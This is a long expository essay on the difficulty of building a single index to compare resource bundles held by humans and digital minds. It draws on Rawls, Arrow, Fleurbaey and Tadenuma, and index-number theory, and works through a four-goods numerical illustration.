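# The index problem for resource bundles divided between humans and digital minds

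## Why anyone would need a single measure of unlike resources

In economics and political philosophy, an index of resources is a rule that ranks people's situations by what they hold, usually by reducing each person's holdings to one number. A bundle is a list of how much of each good, such as housing or food, one holder has. The simplest kind of index multiplies each amount by a weight, which is how much one unit of that good adds to the index, and sums the results. Economists use indexes to compare living standards between countries or between years, and the philosopher John Rawls needed one for his primary goods, the things he presumed people want whatever else they want.

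Nobody needs an index to compare holdings of a single good. If Ann has ten sacks of rice and Ben has eight, Ann has more. But suppose Ann also has two bolts of cloth and Ben has five. If a sack and a bolt count equally, Ben leads by 13 to 12, but if a sack counts double, Ann leads by 22 to 21. The quantities alone don't determine who has more overall, so someone has to supply the weights.

A few comparisons need no weights. If Ann had more rice and more cloth than Ben, she would be better off however much each good counted. This follows from the principle of dominance, which holds that whoever has more of every good is better off. Dominance cannot rank two holders when each has more of something, which is the usual case.

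The other obvious guide is Ann's own preference ordering, which ranks all the bundles she might have from best to worst, with ties allowed. It shows which bundles she prefers to others, but not how strongly she prefers them or whether she is doing better than Ben. Under a second principle, respect for preferences, the index must rank a mind higher with bundle A than with bundle B if that mind prefers A to B. An index that ranked Ann lower after a swap she was glad to make would not be measuring her situation as she sees it.

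### Digital minds and their share of "resources"

Among humans, rough weights for different resources often work well enough, because everyone needs food and somewhere to sleep. Those weights stop working well once some claimants are digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and are assumed here, for the sake of argument, to have interests that count. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense even if it felt nothing, but they do not think today's systems qualify. They note that artificial persons could live on compute (computing power) and energy, where humans need food and shelter. Artificial persons would have no use for health care, though they might need somebody to maintain their hardware.

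In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain how this difference in needs can create a conflict. They list nine ways digital minds might become "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Software can be copied quickly, and keeping a digital mind running may cost far less than keeping a human body alive. Given enough hardware, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures, or give it wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a particular red button.

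In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one, which is a powerful reason to favour the digital minds in a shortage. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Milder principles also cause problems. If a fast-growing population of digital minds is as entitled to a basic income as humans are, an equal payment to all would fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment set to benefit everyone equally would go mostly to the minds that are cheapest to run.

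Parts of this are open to doubt. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive, and that a large number of digital minds doesn't prove that each uses resources efficiently. It also observes that many states pay disability benefits and few people regard these as unfair to everyone else, so a higher basic income for humans, who need more, might be fair too. That reply depends on what one measures, because a human who gets more money than a digital mind may get the same number of months of life from it.

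The worry does not depend on accepting utilitarianism, either. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that the general principles endorsed in all three books invite a radical demotion of human interests, but that the books' proposals are fairly conservative.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. They compare three policies: all resources to humans, all resources to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary humans, they suggest, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world enormously rich. The Arb Research post calls this step unclear. Presumably they assume that extra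 resources help less and less once life is very good, but Bostrom had allowed in an earlier essay that people might discover new and expensive ways of living better still.

Nobody can calculate 0.01% of "resources" without first deciding how much land equals how much compute, because the total is a sum of unlike things that have to be weighted. Shulman and Bostrom measure resources in energy in one passage, dollars in another and income in a third, and these may give different splits. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the three policies and adds some minimum shares. It proposes that every person should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe, which comes to about 0.0008% for eight billion people. It also suggests, more tentatively, that present-day humanity should control something like 10% of all accessible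 "natural resources and wealth". The second figure is more than ten thousand times the first, and the paper gives no unit for either.

Resources on Earth are hard to convert into one another. A surplus of electricity, for example, does not produce another hectare in the middle of a city. In the very long run, though, there may be only one resource. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* takes this view when discussing how to divide galaxies among people. It argues that a galaxy ultimately provides negentropy, roughly the capacity to do useful work before everything runs down, and that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. If every holder could turn negentropy into whatever it needed, there would be one good and no index problem.

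Comparing well-being directly, instead of resources, also requires weights. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, the standard way of deriving a numerical utility from an agent's choices fixes the strength of a preference only relative to that agent's other preferences. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand would leave the choices the same. Putting two minds on a common scale takes some further assumption, and the assumptions that give every agent an equal say may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object on more political grounds. A state that must weigh one citizen's wish for a nature reserve against another's equally strong wish for a golf course has to judge which wishes matter more, from a perspective that reasonable citizens will reject. They add that a liberal state should not inspect its citizens' inner lives at all. Measuring what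 people hold avoids that inspection, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### An illustration with four goods

This example uses invented numbers. One human and one digital mind share a total of 100 units each of living space, food, compute and storage. The digital mind takes up some living space because its machines have to stand somewhere. The human uses some compute and storage, as most people now do.

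| | Living space | Food | Compute | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One unit of the human's life takes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit of the digital mind's life takes | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The human holds | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The digital mind holds | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Left over | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Both have fixed-proportion needs: only goods in a set ratio meet them, so extra amounts of one good alone are useless. (Economists call these Leontief preferences.) How much life a bundle supports therefore depends on whichever good runs out first. Writing *s*, *f*, *c* and *m* for the amounts of living space, food, compute and storage in a bundle:

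- units of the human's life = the smallest of *s*/4, *f*/4, *c* and *m*
- units of the digital mind's life = the smallest of *s*, *c*/4 and *m*/2

Each prefers a bundle that supports more units of its own life, and that fixes its whole preference ordering.

Fixed proportions keep the arithmetic short, but they are a simplification, especially for the digital mind. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares an AI agent's need for compute with a human's need for food, but notes that an agent can do more with more compute, since it can run more copies and take more steps of reasoning. A real digital mind might well find a use for extra compute even without more of the other resources.

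So who has more? Dominance cannot rank the two, since the human has more living space and food and the digital mind more compute and storage. If every unit counts the same, the human has 200 and the digital mind 140. If a unit of compute counts three times as much as a unit of anything else, the human has 240 and the digital mind 300. In general, the human's lead is

60 × (weight of living space) + 80 × (weight of food) − 60 × (weight of compute) − 20 × (weight of storage).

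If living space and compute have the same weight, those two terms cancel, leaving 80 units of food against 20 of storage. The human is then ahead unless a unit of storage counts for more than four units of food. But the digital mind has no use for food, and if food is weighted by its value to the digital mind, which is zero, the digital mind is ahead.

Requiring an index to respect preferences does not settle whether the human or the digital mind ranks higher now. Each currently gets 20 units of life. With the digital mind's bundle, the human would have no food and so no life, while the digital mind would get 5 units of life with the human's bundle. Each therefore prefers its own bundle, and an index that respects preferences must rank each higher with that bundle than with the other's.

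The figures match at 20 because the division gives both the human and the digital mind the largest equal number of units that the supply allows. But a unit of human life and a unit of a digital mind's life are different things, and somebody chose the size of each. If the digital mind's unit were half as large, the same bundle would give it 40 units, so the matching figures don't establish that the two shares are equal.

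A percentage of total "resources" depends heavily on how each resource is weighted. In the same figures, the human holds 80% of the living space and food and 20% of the compute and storage. Different weights can put the human's share of the total anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the digital mind's anywhere from zero to 80%.

A percentage needs no weights if it is applied to each good separately. An even split would then give both parties 50 units of everything. Each could live 12.5 units on that, with the human running out of living space and food first and the digital mind running out of compute first. Each would lose more than a third of the life it has under the division in the table, and the digital mind would be left with 50 units of food. A 99.99% split of every good would be similarly odd, because nearly all the world's food would go to digital minds, which do not eat.

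### Goods that both sides use

If the human wanted only living space and food, and the digital mind only compute and storage, each could have everything it wanted. One could still ask which was better supplied, but the answer would not affect how to divide the resources. The human and the digital mind conflict because they use some of the same goods. In the illustration, both use three of the goods. Only living space and compute run out, so the two compete for these at the margin, while some food and storage are left over.

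*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes software, design and automated production cheap while land, location, energy connections, human attention and specialised compute stay fixed or grow slowly. Cheap software does not ease the competition between homes and data centres for land and grid connections, and it may intensify it if people and firms spend the money they save on the things that remain scarce.

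Recent work on sharing an economy with AI systems mostly measures something simpler than a mixed bundle. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which AI can produce either a consumption good for humans or copies of itself, and human consumption can fall to zero as AI is used to make more AI. Because the human loss is in a single good, it can be measured without weighting one good against another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses fair allocation to AI agents, but largely because the agents may represent people, and an unfair allocation among agents could lead to an unfair distribution of value among those people. It distinguishes the resources agents receive to pursue their goals from the value they then create.

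Trade is another way to avoid needing a common measure. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans might then promise an AI some computing power in return for the cure to a deadly cancer. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, which it can judge from its own preferences alone. But trade starts from what each side already owns, and a bargain between a rich party and a poor one can please both without showing that the original holdings were fair.

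Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* uses GDP as a common measure. It argues that humans would gain in the long run even if AI agents with legal rights consumed half of all "economic resources", because faster growth would eventually make GDP more than double what it would otherwise have been. GDP is an index that adds up unlike goods using market prices as weights. Suppose it doubles because compute has become plentiful, while the amount of land stays the same. Humans with half the new total would have as much as before by this measure, but they might have less room to live in because the AI agents need space for their machines.

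## Choosing which goods to count and in what units

Choosing the goods for an index is already part of choosing the weights. Decancq and Lugo (2010) point out in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* that leaving something off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

Rawls's description of primary goods suggests a seemingly fair test for the list: a good counts only if people want it whatever else they want. Food passes for humans, who have to eat whatever their plans, but fails for the digital mind, which has no use for it. The digital mind cannot run without compute, so compute passes for it. Compute fails for humans because, although the human in the illustration uses a little, everyone lived without computers until the twentieth century. Storage fails for humans for the same reason.

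If the index counts only goods that both kinds of mind need, it includes only living space. This would put the human ahead by 80 to 20, but it would ignore the compute that keeps the digital mind running. Counting any good that either kind of mind needs would include all four goods, but it would also credit the human for food that the digital mind could never want.

Rawls listed income and wealth rather than food, and money can buy either food or compute. But a bundle's value in money depends on prices, which are themselves weights.

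### Goods that some minds never use

An index could perhaps keep all four goods but ignore what each mind thinks of the goods it never has. In *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?*, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007) studied a closely related idea. They wanted to rank allocations (full lists of who gets what) without using anyone's preferences over unavailable goods. Such preferences are hard to discover, as with what people in the 17th century would have thought of mobile phones, and they may seem irrelevant. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a society that divides bread and wine fairly, giving wine-lovers more wine and less bread. If all the wine is then destroyed, Arrow felt, the wine-lovers have no claim to extra bread.

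Fleurbaey and Tadenuma combined this idea with the weak requirement that if everybody prefers one allocation to another, the ranking must place it higher. In many cases the two requirements together allow only a "dictatorial" ranking, which follows one individual's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

In the working-paper version, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2005) show how this happens with two castaways, Robinson and Friday. Suppose there is only bread, and society judges it better for Robinson to have 8 units and Friday 5 than for Robinson to have 10 and Friday 1. Now imagine the same two divisions with wine instead of bread. The castaways' tastes might happen to be such that

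- both prefer what they get from the 8–5 division of wine to what they get from the 8–5 division of bread
- both prefer what they get from the 10–1 division of bread to what they get from the 10–1 division of wine.

Then 8–5 in wine beats 8–5 in bread, which beats 10–1 in bread, which beats 10–1 in wine. So 8–5 is better than 10–1 for wine too. But the castaways' opinions of bread are not supposed to matter when there is only wine to divide, so 8–5 must be better whatever those opinions are. Similar arguments with other quantities show that in every division of a single good, society must prefer any gain for Friday, however small, to any gain for Robinson, even though it started with only a mild judgement in favour of equality.

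The argument extends to mixtures of bread and wine if enough bread alone could make each castaway as well off as any mixture. It fails if Robinson would rather have one unit of each than any amount of bread or wine alone. In general, dictatorship is unavoidable unless every good is indispensable to somebody, meaning that person could not do without it however much they had of the others. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma think it is far more realistic to assume that some ordinary goods are indispensable to nobody, because a modern economy contains millions of goods and people could live well without most of them.

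They also examine a stronger condition, which ignores each individual's preferences over goods that the individual does not consume, as the proposal does for food and the digital mind. Under this condition, a ranking can avoid dictatorship only if at least one individual finds every good indispensable. The human in the illustration does, since human life there requires some of all four goods. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that everyone always wants more of every good, and the digital mind doesn't want food.

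Fleurbaey and Tadenuma themselves raise a more basic objection to the stronger condition. If Robinson has only bread and Friday has only wine, nobody can tell whether both would gain from a swap without knowing what each thinks of the other's good. The objection is more serious for digital minds, because a human and a digital mind without food both have zero food in their bundles, and we can tell which one is starving only from their preferences.

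Fleurbaey and Tadenuma's preferred solution is to rank broader things than particular goods. People can do without singing or without hiking, but they may not be able to enjoy life without any recreation. If the list includes "recreation" instead of singing and hiking, each entry is indispensable and a non-dictatorial ranking becomes possible. The broader entries could be properties that goods supply, such as calories, or what the economist Amartya Sen calls functionings, which are things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma add that humans are similar enough for researchers to compare their achievements in literacy, nutrition and health.

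That last step is much harder once some of the minds are digital. Food and electricity could both be counted as "sustenance", which every mind needs, but someone would then have to decide how many kilowatt-hours equal a meal.

### Merging and splitting goods

Broad categories create another difficulty, because grouping goods changes how much each one counts. If an index adds up each holder's shares of the total supply, giving every entry on the list the same weight, the human in the illustration scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 and the digital mind scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.4. Merging living space and food into one category called "upkeep", and averaging the shares within it, lowers the human's score to 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the digital mind's to 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.3, which puts the digital mind ahead.

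Other lists give other results:

| Entries on the list | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Living space, food, compute, storage | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Upkeep, compute, storage | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Living space, food, hardware (compute and storage merged) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Upkeep, hardware | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Living space, compute, storage (food left out) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Living space, food, two kinds of compute, storage | 2.2 | 2.2 |

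The last row assumes that each holder has the same share of both kinds of compute. Each list has some justification, since living space and food both keep a human body going, and engineers distinguish between kinds of processor. But merging two goods halves the weight of each, and splitting a good in two doubles its weight, even though the weights look equal in every row.

Computer scientists have considered the same sum of shares for dividing a computing cluster, under a rule called asset fairness that gives every user the same total. In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe this as a natural policy but show that it can leave a user worse off than an equal split would. Their cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks takes 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each of the second user's takes 1 processor and 2 gigabytes.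 Asset fairness lets the first user run 15 tasks, on 30 processors and 30 gigabytes, and the second user 20 tasks, on 20 processors and 40 gigabytes. Both totals come to 60, but the first user has only about 43% of each resource and could run 17 tasks with half of each.

Under asset fairness, neither user would prefer the other's bundle, and neither can gain by lying about what a task needs. But Ghodsi and colleagues reject it because it can leave a user worse off sharing a cluster than having an equal part of it to themselves. They would instead equalise each user's share of whichever resource that user takes the largest fraction of.

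In the four-goods illustration, asset fairness would leave the human worse off for needing food. A unit of the human's life takes 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 units of goods, and a unit of the digital mind's takes 1 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 7. The supply of every good is 100, so equal totals mean 7 units of life for the human to every 10 for the digital mind. Compute runs out when the human has 14.9 units of life and the digital mind 21.3, compared with 20 each in the original division. Food makes up 40% of the human's total, although the digital mind has no use for it and about 40 units of it would go to waste. If food were not counted, the same rule would give the human 20.6 units of life and the digital mind 17.6.

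### Equal weights and statistical weights

The best-known index with equal weights is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by income, health and education. *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008), an earlier draft of their survey, reviews the case for weighting these equally. Equal weights are simple, and they may also be the best anyone can do. Mayer and Jencks, who weighted ten kinds of hardship equally, said they would have preferred to follow the views of legislators and the public but had no reliable way of finding them out. There is also some evidence that experts agree with equal weights. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to score the importance of each component of the Human Development Index from 0 to 10, and the average weights did not differ significantly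 from equal ones.

This defence is reasonable for an index of human development but weaker for a mixed population, because the researchers were humans judging what matters in human lives. A similar survey about food and compute would measure how much humans think compute should count.

Equal weights can also conceal odd trade-offs. In the Human Development Index as it stood in 2008, an extra year of life expectancy counted the same as nearly $7,000 of income per person in Belgium, but only about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The economist Martin Ravallion had already criticised the index for valuing life so much less in poor countries.

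The choice of weights can matter a great deal even when all the goods are familiar. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study by Becker and colleagues that used standard measures such as climate, health and security to compare the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could rank first, and 59 could rank either first or last.

Some researchers try to avoid choosing weights by calculating them from the data. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation between cases. Its defenders want to prevent double counting. Income, health and education tend to rise and fall together, so an index that adds them up may count nearly the same thing three times. Statistical methods can reduce the weight of measures that overlap. This would help with the split in the last row of the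 table above, since two kinds of compute that always go together would show up as near-duplicates.

But a method that uses only correlations does not take into account whether a good is worth having. Decancq and Lugo report that principal component analysis gave negative weights to some parts of an environmental index, so improving on them lowered the score. The same would happen in the illustration, where the human has more living space and food and the digital mind has more compute and storage. The method would give one of these pairs positive weights and the other negative weights, so either extra compute or extra food would lower its holder's score. In a larger population the pattern would be less exact, but the problem would remain as long as humans held most of the food and digital minds most of the compute.

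Some statistical weights depend on how many individuals lack something. Decancq and Lugo describe one school that gives more weight to rarer hardships, because it is worse to lack what nearly everyone else has, and another that gives more weight to common ones. Under either approach, copying a digital mind a million times would change the weight of food, since each copy would count as one more individual without food.

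A third approach gives everybody the benefit of the doubt by using the weights that give each of them the highest score. All the weight would go on living space or food for the human and on compute for the digital mind, so both would score 0.8. Decancq and Lugo object that a good does not become more important to someone's life just because they have a lot of it. They also doubt that scores with different weights are comparable.

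Decancq and Lugo see a dilemma for all these methods of setting weights. Setting weights from data alone means deriving what ought to matter from what is the case, which the philosopher David Hume held to be impossible. Setting them from value judgements avoids that problem, but it means judging some individuals' lives by values they do not share.

### Changing the units

Even after the list of goods and their weights are settled, a weighted sum depends on the units. Measuring compute in units a third of the size has the same effect as tripling its weight. In the illustration, the human leads 200 to 140 before this change and the digital mind leads 300 to 240 after it, although their holdings are the same.

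Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives a real example from the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, a measure of sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200, while one of phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310. The average of the two fell from 258 to 255, which suggests that pollution decreased overall. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth of the size, the average instead rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

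Scientists can sometimes set an index's weights by measuring an effect that its components share. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise water, and a tonne of phosphorus has about ten times the effect of a tonne of nitrogen, so an index of over-fertilisation can weight them ten to one by mass, whatever unit of mass is used. Food and compute share no such effect. The closest is the length of life they support, but there is no common unit for human life and a digital mind's life either.

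Measuring each good as a share of its total supply removes the units, since 80% of the land is 80% in acres or hectares, but it makes the result depend on the total supply. Suppose the supply of food grew to eight times its present size and the extra food sat in a warehouse. The human's share of food would fall from 80% to 10%, and the human's total score would fall from 2.0 to 1.3. The digital mind's score would stay at 1.4, which would put it ahead even though neither bundle had changed.

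Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indexes give the same ranking in any units. They considered quantities that have a true zero, such as weights and areas, where each unit can change independently of the others. If all the amounts are positive, and the ranking is continuous (tiny changes in a bundle never make its place in the ranking jump) and rises with every good, then it must be a weighted geometric mean. Instead of adding the amounts, this kind of index multiplies them, after raising each one to a power. With the letters used earlier for the four goods, it is

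*s*^α × *f*^β × *c*^γ × *m*^δ

where the exponents α, β, γ and δ are positive and do the work of weights. Changing the unit of compute multiplies everyone's score by the same number, so the order stays the same. The Dutch pollution figures show this: their geometric mean falls in both sets of units.

A small example shows why only a weighted geometric mean ranks bundles the same way whatever units are used. Suppose a bundle with 10 units of compute and 40 of food ranks equal to one with 20 of each. If we halve the size of the compute unit and double the size of the food unit, the first bundle becomes 20 of each, and the second becomes 40 of compute and 10 of food. If units make no difference, these must rank equal too. Doubling the compute therefore always makes up for halving the food, however much of each there is. An index with fixed percentage trade-offs of this kind is a weighted geometric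 mean.

The theorem does not determine the exponents, so somebody still has to decide how much each good matters. In the illustration without food, the digital mind leads by 40 to about 32 if the exponents are equal. The human leads if the exponent on living space is larger than the exponent on compute plus half the exponent on storage.

Including food in the index again causes a worse problem. The index multiplies the amounts of the goods, so the digital mind, which has no food, scores zero however much compute it has. The theorem does not cover zero amounts, but they are normal for minds with different needs. If the digital mind gave up 4 units of compute for 1 unit of food, its score would rise above zero, even though it would lose a unit of life and gain something it cannot use. The index therefore does not match the digital mind's preferences.

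Geometric means still have advantages when everyone needs every good, and the Human Development Index now uses one. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, note that a geometric mean is less sensitive to rescaling, that extra amounts of a good add less and less to it, and that it penalises uneven results. The penalty is arguably appropriate for a country with high incomes and poor health, but not for a digital mind with plenty of compute and no food, because the digital mind doesn't need food.

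One can also reject the demand behind the theorem. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that such demands rest on a confusion between two kinds of change. If the number for someone's land doubles, the unit may have become half as large, or the person may have twice as much land. A change of unit should never affect the ranking, but a real change in the amount of land might. Their target is a different theorem, about combining measurements made on different types of scale, but the argument applies here too. Suppose a weighted sum counts one hectare as much as a thousand hours on a particular processor. If we switch to acres and convert the weight along with the amount, the ranking will not change.

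This makes weighted sums acceptable again, including sums that give the digital mind a sensible score when it has no food. But using the rule requires deciding how many processor hours a hectare is worth, and a human and a digital mind could give very different answers.

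## Taking the weights from a representative's preferences

If a human and a digital mind would exchange land for compute at different rates, an index could use the rate of whichever is worse off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls proposed a procedure of this kind for his primary goods. He needed it for his difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Applying that principle requires knowing who the least advantaged are and what would make them better off.

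Rawls begins by taking some goods out of the index. In a just society, he argues, everyone has the same basic liberties and a fair chance at any position. These take priority over material gains, so nobody has to decide how much income would make up for losing freedom of speech. People still differ in income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of authority. Rawls compares these holdings by dominance. People in better positions frequently have more of each good, and comparing their holdings then requires no detailed weights.

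For the remaining group, the least advantaged, Rawls finds the weights by taking the standpoint of a typical member, or "representative", and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for that person to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

This procedure is attractive partly because the index follows the preferences of the people it is supposed to help. The procedure also needs little information. Once we know which position is worst, we need only the representative's ranking of bundles, and we don't have to measure how much worse off that person is than everyone else.

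In *The Indexing Problem*, Wolff complains that Rawls avoids the problem by assuming that the people with the least income also have the least power. Critics of American welfare policy had argued that some benefits raise poor people's incomes while making them dependent on officials. If so, the least advantaged may have to choose between more income and more power. Asking a representative which they prefer settles this only if most of the group would choose the same way.

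### Arrow's objection and Arneson's dilemma

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, raised a more general objection. He imagined one person satisfied with water and soy flour, and another desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before the phylloxera insect ruined the French vineyards. If their incomes are equal, an index based on income counts them as equally well off. This result is much harder to accept in his second example, a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 a year of treatment to be roughly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. The index counts this person as no worse off than a healthy person with the same income.

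Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but then somebody would have to decide how much income makes up for how much illness. Arrow concluded that once there is more than one primary good, weighting them is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare, the problem the list was meant to avoid. He granted that Rawls needs less information than a utilitarian does, because the difference principle requires knowing who is worse off but not by how much.

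In *Social unity and primary goods*, Rawls (1982) treats the two cases differently. He argues that citizens help to form their own tastes, and that people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect. He thinks it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight. He sets special medical needs aside by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He hopes that legislators can deal with ordinary illness, but concedes that if they can't, the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned.

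A digital mind's need for compute is more like the haemophiliac's need for treatment than a taste for claret. The digital mind didn't cultivate this need, just as humans didn't cultivate their need for food. The argument about tastes therefore applies to neither need, and the assumption of a normal range excludes the difference between human and digital needs, which is the difference that matters here.

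Rawls holds people responsible for their ends because they can revise those ends, and software may be much easier to revise than a human. If engineers could make a digital mind content to run at half speed, someone might use the argument about claret to justify giving it less.

In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson presented the problem of weights as a dilemma, which Fleurbaey (2006) discusses in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. If the index uses the same weights for everybody, anyone whose preferences differ from the representative's can complain that somebody else's idea of a good life determines how well off they are. But if it uses each individual's own weights, it seems to measure welfare, and Rawls wanted to measure resources.

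Common weights can easily favour whoever chooses them. Wolff describes a points system that a consulting firm designed to set salaries at the retailer Sears. An executive visited workplaces and scored each job for physical effort, dexterity, judgement, responsibility and so on. A store manager's job with 5,134 points, at $11 a point, would pay $56,474. The system routinely gave more points to mental work than to manual work, and especially high points for directing other people. Wolff thinks the firm built the index to justify the high pay of the executives at the top. Humans who chose the weights for a population that included digital minds would be similarly tempted to favour themselves.

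The four-goods illustration shows a problem with individual weights. A simple way to base weights on a mind's needs is to weight each good by the amount that mind needs for one unit of life. For living space, food, compute and storage, the human's weights are then 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the digital mind's are 1, 0, 4 and 2. If each uses its own weights, the human scores 680 and the digital mind 420. But these scores depend on the length chosen for each mind's unit of life. Doubling the digital mind's unit would raise its score from 420 to 840.

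Fleurbaey thinks there is a third option, which respects everyone's preferences without measuring anyone's welfare. Rawls took a different line, and defended common weights.

### Rawls's assumption of similar needs

Rawls replied in 1982 that constructing an index of primary goods is "a moral and practical problem", and that the index is not meant to measure some psychological quantity accurately. Citizens with conflicting ideas of the good life need a public standard for settling their claims, and they can agree on one without agreeing about whose life is going best.

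He based this standard on two abilities that he attributed to all citizens: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and revise an idea of what makes life good. In symbols, he wrote the index as

*g* = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *p*)

where *x*ᵢ is the bundle of primary goods that person *i* holds and *p* lists the features that all citizens share. The list *p* is the same for everyone, so the same function *f* applies to everyone, whatever they happen to want.

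If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that an AI system could be a person in Rawls's sense, a digital mind could have both abilities. But Rawls derived the list of goods and their importance from these abilities together with "the normal conditions of human social life", and a digital mind does not live under those conditions. The two abilities might justify freedom of thought for humans and digital minds alike, but we can't use them to work out, even roughly, how much compute is worth a meal.

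Rawls later stated the assumption openly in *Political Liberalism* (1993), in a passage that Fleurbaey quotes. He supposes that all citizens need roughly the same kind of primary goods to carry out their plans, and writes that without assumptions of this kind the index problem is "known to be insoluble".

Some of the theory still works without that assumption. Equal liberties don't require an index, and each kind of mind's weights can still be used to identify the worst off of that kind. But if *p* differs between humans and digital minds, there are two functions, and neither shows whether the worst-off human has more or less than the worst-off digital mind.

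### A procedure that never settles

Under Rawls's procedure, the right weights are those of the worst-off party, which might seem enough to determine which of the two sets to use. In the illustration, the human holds 80, 80, 20 and 20 units of the four goods, and the digital mind holds 20, 0, 80 and 40.

- With the human's weights, the human scores 320 + 320 + 20 + 20 = 680 and the digital mind scores 80 + 0 + 80 + 40 = 200.
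- With the digital mind's weights, the human scores 80 + 0 + 80 + 40 = 200 and the digital mind scores 20 + 0 + 320 + 80 = 420.

Suppose we start with the human's weights. By those weights the digital mind is worst off, so we should use its weights instead. But by the digital mind's weights the human is worst off, so we should go back to the human's. The procedure never settles on either set.

Rawls defines the least advantaged as the people with the lowest index, but the index takes its weights from the least advantaged, so the definitions are circular. This is not a problem when everyone's weights are similar, because anyone's weights will identify the same people.

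Using needs as weights is a simplification, because minds with fixed-proportion needs don't trade goods at constant rates. But their actual preferences lead to the same circle. Each prefers its own bundle to the other's, so each judges, by its own standards, that the other has less. The procedure fails this way whenever two parties each prefer what they already have, although that is normally a goal when dividing resources.

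If the human and the digital mind swapped bundles, each would prefer the bundle the other then held, and the procedure would confirm either one's weights, because each would be worst off by their own weights. The human would score 200 to the digital mind's 680 with the human's weights, and the digital mind would score 200 to the human's 420 with the digital mind's weights.

The procedure gives a single answer only when both sets of weights rank the same party last, as they would if the digital mind lost 60% of everything it holds. It would then score 80 against the human's 680 by the human's weights, and 168 against the human's 200 by its own. So the procedure can identify a party that is very badly off. But the weights are a rough guide even in this case, because the digital mind would still get 8 units of life from what it had left and only 5 from the human's bundle.

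In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also suggests simpler ways to identify the least advantaged, such as counting everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. These definitions avoid the circularity because they fix in advance which goods identify the worst off. In a comparison between a human and a digital mind, the choice of goods would determine which one counts as worse off, because the digital mind has less living space and the human has less compute.

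### Averaging the weights

If neither party's set of weights is acceptable, we could average the two. Fleurbaey finds Rawls's appeal to a representative vague, and thinks it seems to involve a kind of averaging anyway. The average weights are 2.5 for living space, 2 for food, 2.5 for compute and 1.5 for storage, which put the human ahead by 440 to 310.

The average still depends on the units we use to measure each mind's life. If the digital mind's units were three times as long, its weights would triple, and the digital mind would lead by 730 to 640. In a larger population, the average would also move towards the more numerous kind of mind, which could be digital minds because they can be copied.

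Another problem is that nobody has the averaged preferences. The digital mind could raise its score by swapping one unit of compute for two units of food, although it would lose a quarter of a unit of life. The index can even rank one division above another that both parties prefer. An even split of all four goods would give each party a score of 425, so a rule that maximizes the lowest score would choose it over the original division, where the digital mind scores 310. But the even split would give each party 12.5 units of life instead of 20.

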